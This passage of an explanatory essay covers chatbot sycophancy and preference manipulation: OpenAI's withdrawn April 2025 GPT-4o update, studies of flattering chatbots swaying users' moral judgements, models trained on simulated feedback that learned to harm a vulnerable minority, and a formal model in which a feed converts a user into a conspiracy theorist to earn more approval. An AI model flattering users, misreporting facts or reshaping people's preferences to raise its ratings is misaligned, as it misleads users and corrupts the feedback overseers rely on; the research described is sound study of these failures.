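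Personalisation also leaves an answer with just one judge. When thousands of people rate a model, a change in one of them hardly affects the score. But if Tom's ratings are the whole score, anything that shifts his standards in the assistant's favour raises it directly, with no one else's reactions to reveal the shift. In the month-long chatbot trial, people's attachment to an assistant and their view of it as a friend could grow while their enjoyment faded. An assistant that closely tracked Tom's ratings or visits would adapt to such changes in him, including those it had caused.

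One protection is to limit what the assistant may adapt. It could learn Tom's taste in length, format and jokes, but it would report the same findings about his accounts to him as to anyone else. Kirk and colleagues mention a related proposal based on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as locally as possible. Tom would decide how his assistant talks, within limits that the public or its representatives set for all assistants, whatever their users want.

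Another option is to borrow from Google's experiment. The assistant could occasionally show Tom the standard reply beside his personalised one, both unlabelled, and a developer could compare his choices with those of new users who have similar stated tastes. If he drifts towards longer answers, the developer can conclude little from that. If he increasingly prefers answers that overstate his profits, the developer can check the sums, which are wrong whatever Tom prefers.

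## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: praise that changes its judges

Tom's assistant, an invented case, might learn from his ratings that he likes to hear his café will succeed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, and the new version had a similar fault. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with, praise or validate its users whatever the merits.

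### What the update changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published that month, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main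 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, the combined score puts an honest answer one point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training makes flattery more likely.

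OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Most users who press thumbs-up after a compliment presumably like the compliment. If so, the thumbs data predicted their approval correctly, and the mistake was to treat that approval as a measure of how good the advice was.

### Why the tests passed it

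Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of people using the old model. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

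The live test couldn't have caught the fault because it relied on the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded. Flattery that earned thumbs-up in training would earn them in the test too.

OpenAI also had expert testers talk to each new model in what staff called "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. Like Sancho's kinsmen, they had noticed a flaw before anyone found its cause. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the users' approval, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

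OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then announced that it would test for sycophancy before releases. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when users' ratings looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

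Blocking a launch on grounds other than approval is the most useful of these changes, because it lets OpenAI reject a model despite high ratings. OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. This would help if users tire of flattery, as the students tired of Kinkade's paintings, but it would help less if months of flattery changed what satisfies them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

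When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that was several hundred thousand people. The protesters missed other versions of GPT-4o, which many people also found warm, rather than the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

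On one reading, OpenAI gave these users' taste too little weight. They liked a warm, talkative assistant, and GPT-5's higher test scores didn't show that they were wrong to. The company had written in April that a single default personality couldn't suit everyone. Someone who writes stories with a chatbot every evening knows better than an engineer which chatbot she enjoys writing with. A company that removes it without notice ignores her on a matter where her response is what counts.

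On the other reading, GPT-4o had itself created the attachment that people cited in its defence. If it worked like the friendly chatbots in the month-long trial, which people missed more even as they enjoyed them less, users' grief at its removal would be weak evidence that it had been good for them.

The protests don't show which reading is right, since we would expect them on either one. They also don't show what most users felt, because people who didn't mind had little reason to post. A blind comparison of the two models by regular users and newcomers could show whether GPT-4o's appeal depended on a history with it. Even if it did, that wouldn't make the attachment false. People also grow fond of a teacher or a violin over time, and we don't usually discount their fondness for that reason.

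Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a different criterion in August 2025. He was comfortable with people using ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach if it helped them towards their own goals. He thought it bad if they felt better after talking but were drifting away from their longer-term well-being, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. This criterion concerns how people's lives are going rather than whether they like the model, and counting protests or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't measure that. Whichever reading is right, long notice and time to save old conversations would have spared these users some distress.

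### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how much chatbots flatter and how the flattery affects people. They first counted how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do.

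The researchers tested the models on three sets of material. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice, for which they compared the models' replies with answers by professional columnists and Reddit users. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

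| Material | Models approved | People approved |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | about 87% | 39% |
| Quarrels where Reddit blamed the poster | 51% | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen |
| Statements about harmful acts | 47% | no comparison |

According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the gap is in percentage points. On personal advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, so the models approved more than twice as often. A 49% relative increase would put the models at only about 58%, but the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, lists rates from 77% to 94%. The paper's chart also labels each model with its difference from the 39%. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 isn't a comparison with people.

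These rates cover only replies that took a side. Most did not, and the researchers excluded those because human checkers couldn't reliably sort them. The preprint's figures imply that, across all replies to the advice questions, models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The ratio is about the same, but the rates are less alarming than 87% suggests. Many of the human answers were also top-voted on Reddit, whose readers may reward bluntness as chatbot users reward agreement.

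The Reddit quarrels show the flattery most plainly. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and blamed the park. But the set includes only people whom the community blamed, so it can't show how reliable a model's verdicts are. That also depends on how often the model clears people whom the community would clear.

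### Conviction, apology and trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, a man tells his parents at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and when she learns the news she cries for the rest of Christmas. Participants read a reply that either sided with the man or told him he was wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded like a friend or a machine, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

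In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the average rating after the flattering replies minus the average after the critical ones.

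| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, named author varied (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The flattered participants were 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

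People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the experiment that varied tone and in the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to ask the same source again. They also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its honesty and good intentions 6% to 9% more. In the live chat, the flattering model's quality rating rose by about half a point, while people's belief that they were in the right rose by a full point. A developer who saw only the ratings would see a modest improvement and miss the larger change in people's beliefs.

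Participants didn't seem to notice what had happened. In the live chat, 7% of those who talked to the flattering model and 8% of those who talked to the critical one called it objective or unbiased without being asked. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in a Stanford article (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

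The study's lack of a neutral chatbot is an important limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They left one out because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The critical model was instructed to find fault with everyone, whatever they had done. The experiments therefore measure the difference between the effects of a flattering model and a critical one, and some of that difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. This matters most in the live chat, where the researchers deliberately asked for quarrels in which either side could be right, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The study also asked about intentions straight after one conversation, so it didn't measure whether anyone's friendships suffered.

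### Agreeable and challenging chatbots

A later experiment included the missing condition, an ordinary chatbot. Braden Hall and William Hart reported it in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it for Korean readers in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

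People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and worked out their thoughts in more detail. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and depth of thought. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of people's actions about as often as the model instructed to flatter when given the same conversations. The ordinary chatbot therefore isn't a neutral midpoint, at least for this kind of conversation.

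Hall and Hart's experiment measured the feeling of learning rather than learning itself. That feeling misled the physics students at Harvard, but for them it went with less effort, and here it went with more. The longer messages are better evidence that the challenged participants were thinking, though people who are contradicted may also write more just to defend themselves.

Lee concludes that people who want agreement have shaped agreeable chatbots by choosing them. The ratings fit this conclusion, but participants also valued what they got from being challenged. Asking only which chatbot they would use again captures their preference for agreement and misses the value they found in being challenged. Each participant also used only one chatbot, so nobody in the experiment chose between them.

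### A good average can hide a harmed minority

Average user approval can also hide harm to a few users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to behave harmfully towards a small, vulnerable minority while treating most of the others normally. Language models played the users, so the result shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often real people would encounter it.

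Suppose a chatbot's 1,000 users usually rate its replies four points, but 20 of them would give five to a harmful kind of reply, and the chatbot gives that reply only to them. The average rating rises from 4.00 to 4.02. A developer would see a tiny improvement and no complaints, and training favours even tiny improvements. The other 980 users never see the harmful replies, so collecting more ratings from people like them won't reveal the problem. Finding it requires reading the conversations of the users most at risk and checking how they fared, using evidence other than their ratings.

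### Fact, taste and influence

A single flattering reply can misreport a fact, appeal to someone's taste and change the person who judges it. These effects need different remedies, but calling them all "sycophancy" tends to hide this.

| What the praise does | Tom's café | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports a fact | The assistant calls a plan sound when the money will run out in six months | The verdict changes when Tom's opinion does | Check it against the figures, and don't let ratings outweigh the check |
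| Pleases a taste | Tom likes some encouragement before bad news | He understands the bad news equally well either way | Let him choose the tone |
| Changes the judge | After months of praise, Tom finds a plain answer hostile | He and new users judge the same replies differently | Get verdicts from people without that history, and look at how he fares |

Some evidence suggests that a developer can separate what people enjoy about sycophancy from what changes their judgements. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports an experiment in which one-sided facts mainly explained why people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly explained their enjoyment. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a warm tone neither strengthened nor weakened sycophancy's effect on people's judgements. An assistant could therefore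 keep the warmth that people enjoy and still give them both sides of the argument.

Training that changes a model's manner may also change its accuracy. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, describes a *Nature* study in which models trained to be friendlier made more factual errors and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed vulnerable. Companies that offer a choice of personalities should therefore test each one for accuracy.

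Flattery about facts is the easiest kind to test for, because the tester can change only the user's opinion. The writer Sam Illingworth describes asking a chatbot about one of his poems. It praised the poem, then agreed when he called it trash, so at least one of those verdicts was useless to him. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) also describes a test by UNESCO and University College London on 15 models that had answered questions about climate correctly. When the researchers objected, all 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

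A similar test works for quarrels, which have no answer key. A developer can describe the same Christmas quarrel to the chatbot twice, once as the husband and once as his sister-in-law. If it blames the other person each time, its verdict depends on who asked. Simple instructions may reduce this behaviour. Lee cites a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which telling a model not to just agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Telling a chatbot to disagree would be no better than flattery, though, because if it finds fault with everyone, its verdict still doesn't depend on what happened.

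For matters of taste, the remedy is to let users openly choose the assistant's manner. Nobody has to justify liking encouragement, and a company that trains it out of every model because some flattery is harmful repeats the mistake that GPT-4o's defenders complained about. The choice should not affect what the assistant reports about Tom's accounts.

Influence on the judge is the hardest part to fix, because the people affected are the least likely to complain. Cheng and colleagues propose warnings, education about AI and audits of models before release. Warnings look like the weakest of these, because telling people in their own experiment that an AI wrote the reply didn't reduce its influence. Audits can use judges who haven't talked to the chatbot, but those judges also need to hear from the other person in the quarrel. Participants who read only the husband's account and a flattering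 reply were swayed by that single message, and an outside rater given the same two texts might be too.

The aim should not be a chatbot with no influence either, since people ask for advice to have their minds changed. The flattering model in the live chat raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical model did. A chatbot also influences the husband when it asks him how the announcement must have felt to a woman who had miscarried three weeks earlier, but he can call her and find out whether the chatbot was right.

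## A conspiracy feed in a formal model: rewards that the system can change

In a single conversation, a chatbot can make a person more certain that he was in the right. A social media feed can influence people for much longer, because many open the same one every day for years, and the clicks that train it come from people it has already influenced. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have modeled this problem mathematically, so that one can calculate when a system gets more approval by changing a person than by pleasing him as he is.

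### Adding the person to the model

Engineers often describe a system that makes a series of choices as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R that gives every step a number. For a video feed, the state might be what Bob has watched so far, the action is the next video, and the reward is 1 if he clicks. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon. Keeping the reward function fixed assumes that Bob would judge the same video the same way next year.

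*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its *Dynamic Reward MDP* adds a set Θ of cognitive states. Each state θ includes anything in Bob that affects his evaluations, such as his preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions affect both the next θ and the next state of the world. Bob can therefore give the same video different scores in different cognitive states.

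This makes the best policy unclear. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that the system's actions could produce.

Carroll and colleagues accept that Bob's opinions can become part of the state of an ordinary MDP once somebody has decided whose opinion scores each step. But the ordinary model doesn't make that decision, and the obvious choice, Bob's opinion at the time, has serious problems.

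### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step the feed can either show him conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his original state or lets him return to it. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| Who is judging | Conspiracy videos | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts | −100 | 10 |
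| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the feed never to show him such videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he loses interest. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the feed maximises *real-time reward*, which means that Bob scores each step according to his opinions at that step. If it shows conspiracy videos throughout, the first step earns −100 from the original Bob and each later step earns 100 from the converted one. Over H steps the total is

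−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon | Nothing | Conspiracy videos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 9,800 |

Compared with doing nothing, converting Bob loses the feed 110 points on the first step and gains it 90 on each later step, so it gives a higher total reward at any horizon of three steps or more. A stronger initial dislike would only delay the net gain. If Bob gave the first video −1,000 instead of −100, a feed that planned 13 steps ahead would still convert him.

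Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two cognitive states where the change is permanent. A system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change a person if the changed person can give a higher average score in the long run than the original person ever would. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is when he clicks.

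Real-time reward adds the two Bobs' scores as if they used the same scale. A defender could say that the totals are right and that Bob is better off converted, since he spends nearly all his time delighted, but that argument depends on the same assumption. Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows what can happen when the scales differ. A person normally gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers being left alone in both states, yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her nine times and stopping on the last step earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185.

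The system gets higher scores by influencing her to score it more generously. Some people would still favour this influence if the scores measured happiness accurately. But scores learned from clicks and ratings may not measure happiness, and here both versions of the person have refused the influence.

### Scoring by Bob's first opinions

*Initial reward* instead ignores the converted Bob's opinions. The feed learns what Bob likes at the start and scores every later step by those preferences. This resembles rigidification, and it works well for the original Bob. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and conspiracy videos earn −1,000, so the feed does nothing.

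But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the feed learns his preferences. Conspiracy videos now earn 1,000 over ten steps and doing nothing earns −1,000. If a friend talks him out of his theories halfway through, Bob will hate the videos, but the feed will still score them at 100 each and use them to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again each month may not help, because if the videos have already converted him back by the next survey, he will ask for more of them.

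A therapy chatbot could do similar harm. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when the chatbot learns his tastes, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he was about to question them.

Initial reward can also lead an assistant to change the preferences a person starts with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He won't pursue it unless an assistant motivates him, and if it does, he will hate the life. An assistant scored by his initial ambition should keep urging him to write, even though he now values each step as a poet at −10. Real-time reward would avoid this by leaving Derek alone, but it converts Bob, whereas initial reward leaves the original Bob alone.

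### The same numbers with a happier story

Most readers will think the feed should respect the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana assigns a reward of −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. When energised, she assigns 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't thank it.

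In this case, many people side with the changed person. Energised Diana seems closer to who Diana wants to be, though one can also think the trainer should respect her wish for a quiet evening. Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so a system that follows it will either turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or leave Diana on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description would tell the cases apart, for instance by recording that the videos mislead Bob. They doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that covers millions of people and topics. The objection still matters because it suggests that designers should record how a change came about as well as how pleased the person is with it afterwards.

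### Eight ways to choose whose approval counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system. The table shows what happens to Bob under each one if he begins with his original opinions and the feed runs for ten steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
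| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier version of him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in opinions he might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the feed | Leaves him alone | Can't help him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the feed may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
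| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses costs that come later |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could arise | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward reflects the idea that people judge an experience best in retrospect, but it gives Bob even less protection than real-time reward. Bob judges the conspiracy videos after they have changed him, so with a single step they earn 100, while doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is similar, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have influenced them.

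Natural shifts reward accounts for the changes people would undergo anyway. It works for Bob, who would have kept his views, but fails for Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Privileged reward is close to Firth's ideal observer, since the designer selects the version of the person with the best judgement. Choosing Bob before the videos and Diana after the workout gives attractive results, but the designer has made the hard decision before the system starts. Even a well-chosen version can cause trouble, since a designer who privileges Derek's ambition will make him a poet.

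Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a qualifying policy such that any change that helps one version would hurt another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The cook she might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so an assistant may encourage her towards one of them. The rule bars the trainer from nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. Since one objecting version is enough to block a policy, the rule can also block changes for the better, which an earlier self would often have objected to.

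Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that Carroll and colleagues find objectionable or is so cautious that the best system does nothing. They admit that their verdicts on the examples are value judgements, and a reader who admires Derek for suffering for his poetry will judge some of the objectives differently. Still, the clash between Bob and Diana doesn't depend on any one verdict about Derek. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a formula to help friends whose wishes change.

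### Shorter horizons and penalties

A short planning horizon would keep the system from converting Bob, because doing so doesn't increase its total reward over one or two steps. It also rules out any plan that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. But some influence increases reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system with a one-step horizon will keep using such headlines, while one that plans further ahead will account for the lost clicks and stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also reward the system for building a habit that the user can't break.

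A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on the video's predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on data from its latest version, and the predictions are accurate, the system converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose.

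Another remedy is to subtract points for changing the user. Carroll and three colleagues tested this on simulated users in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They scored each recommender three times, using different versions of the same users.

| Whose preferences score the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
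| Users as they became | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they began | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would have become with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored highest with the users it had changed, but their earlier selves would have found it worthless. With the penalty, that score fell by about 30%, and the recommender did reasonably well on all three measures. The lower score is worth accepting if the simulated users resemble real people. However, random recommendations are an odd model of life without the recommender. The penalty would also discourage a feed from getting someone interested in astronomy.

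Doing nothing is hard to define for a feed, since a feed must put something at the top of the page. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site ranking posts by readers' votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

### How much feeds change real people

Social media companies control their ranking systems, so outside researchers have found ways to reorder feeds without the companies' help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed on X. The feed arrived in batches of 35 posts, including five ads. The extension sent the posts' text to a server, which identified the political posts and reordered the feed before the volunteer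 saw it.

The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, with 1,256 people. Some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the reordering of their feeds must have caused the difference. The change was small, but it took only ten days and involved only some of the posts.

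Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned people to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. After several months, the alternative rankings had lowered an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. That is tiny, though it could add up across a population. Only 5,294 people still had the extension in January 2025. The researchers had also recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer, so the results may not hold for people who scroll on their phones.

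By contrast, Andrew Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarization when they moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The users did spend much less time on the platforms. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, whereas the X experiment targeted hostile posts specifically.

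These experiments are evidence that a feed can change Bob, but they don't show that feeds learn to change people *because* the changed people click more, which is the risk in the model. Google's advertising experiments come closer, because the ads changed the clicks that the company measured. There, considering long-term effects favoured users, who ended up seeing fewer ads. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

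### Extensions of the model

Bob has a single cognitive state and no say in what he watches. Later work relaxes both assumptions. *Constructive Alignment* divides a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. This matters because a feed could leave Bob's values intact while training him to reach for his phone every ten minutes, and a measure based on his clicks would not distinguish the two. The paper also points out that asking people what they prefer can change their answers, so even a designer who only wants to record Bob's preferences may influence them.

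*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and take this into account when deciding whether to consume a recommendation. If Bob did this, he might close the app after the first video, and the feed would never receive its later rewards. This protection would be weakest when the drift is slow or when Bob welcomes it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a whole population instead of one user. It examines how closely a system should follow people's preferences when their circumstances are changing and they influence one another. The system's past recommendations can also end up in its future training data and make people's choices more alike. Designers would then have trouble finding uninfluenced users, whom several of the eight objectives require for comparison.

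A system that learns which of Bob's preferences are the right ones, instead of relying on a designer to choose, can still steer what it learns. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post about a 2020 paper on learning rewards, explains that this can happen even when the learning process starts with a reasonable guess and updates it on evidence, unless the designers impose further conditions. For example, a feed that has to ask Bob which version of him is the real one can influence his answer by choosing when to ask.

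*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies real people's judgements about who should receive a kidney. Some people's preferences changed over time, and the paper considers several possible reasons. A person may have thought harder about the patients, in which case an AI system should follow her later answers. She may have stopped weighing all the information, in which case her earlier, more careful answers are the better guide. Or she may not have settled views yet, in which case developers should show her more cases before training on any of her answers. Each reason calls for a different training method, but a developer who has only her choices may be unable to tell which applies.

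## Learning to love classical music: cultivating taste and manipulating it

We couldn't tell Bob's conspiracy videos from Diana's workouts by approval scores alone, so we also have to look at how a change in someone's preferences came about. Classical music is a useful example because people often set out to acquire a taste for it, but anyone who controls what they hear can also give them tastes they never sought.

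### Wanting to value something one doesn't yet value

The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation course to learn to value classical music, which she doesn't yet value much. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, says the student has to work to stay awake.

Callard calls this *aspiration*, the attempt to acquire a value that one can't yet fully grasp. She thinks the process is more like learning than deciding. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she rejects the view that students simply decide to care about music, because they don't know what there is to care about until they are most of the way there. She also rejects the view that teachers and recordings simply shape them. Students would then have no part in forming what they care about, and people who come to love music usually remember working at it.

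In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls the kind of reason such a student acts on "proleptic", meaning that she knows it is defective. Part of it appeals to what she already wants, such as a good grade or a reputation for being cultured. The rest refers to whatever will motivate her once she loves music, which she can't yet describe. Unlike a classmate who wants only the grade, she is embarrassed to care about grades and hopes to stop needing them.

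Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard makes the student too ignorant. Something presumably drew her to the course, perhaps a piece she enjoyed. She then already understands a little of what is good in music and wants more of it. Hoping to get more from a class than she can foresee is an ordinary reason to take one. Callard's student seems to respect music without wanting to hear it. Wolfson's student is more like most people who sign up for such a course. She also has some protection against a bad teacher, since she can notice whether the lessons deepen the enjoyment that brought her there.

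### Judging a change by the values it replaces

The philosopher L. A. Paul has described a harder problem. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the durian, a fruit nobody can evaluate from other people's reports of its taste. Some experiences also change what a person cares about, as falling in love for the first time does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

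Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they sincerely tell you it is the best thing ever, but the change has replaced the values they once had. You can judge the choice by your present values, which you would soon give up as a vampire, or by theirs, which becoming a vampire produced.

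In *Aspiration*, Thomason reports Callard's reply that people rarely change in one leap. Those who decide to have a child have usually imagined it for years and watched how other people's children behave, so the decision is part of a longer, more gradual change. This account fits the music student, who can try three weeks of the course and drop out. Wolfson notes that a new parent can't do that. A streaming service also changes people gradually, but a listener can stop the change only if she notices it.

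### Old birds and the poultry-keeper

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis contrasts grown birds that teach young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". His human example is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. A father who believes this is passing on the best understanding he has, while one who thinks only that it would be useful for his son to believe it is treating the boy as the poultry-keeper treats his birds, though he may use the same words.

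Lewis argues that the contrast depends on objective values that bind teacher and pupil alike. Without them, he thinks, anyone who shapes another person's values is imposing his own wishes. Joe Carlsmith disagrees in an essay on who should control the values of the future. In his view, people who doubt that values are objective can still care whether someone consented to the influence, understood what she was getting into and was free to decline. They can also care how the influence works. Carlsmith is happy for people to offer him thought experiments that might win him over to their moral views, but he wouldn't want them to do it by adjusting his brain directly. Objective values also wouldn't excuse forcing people to hold the right ones.

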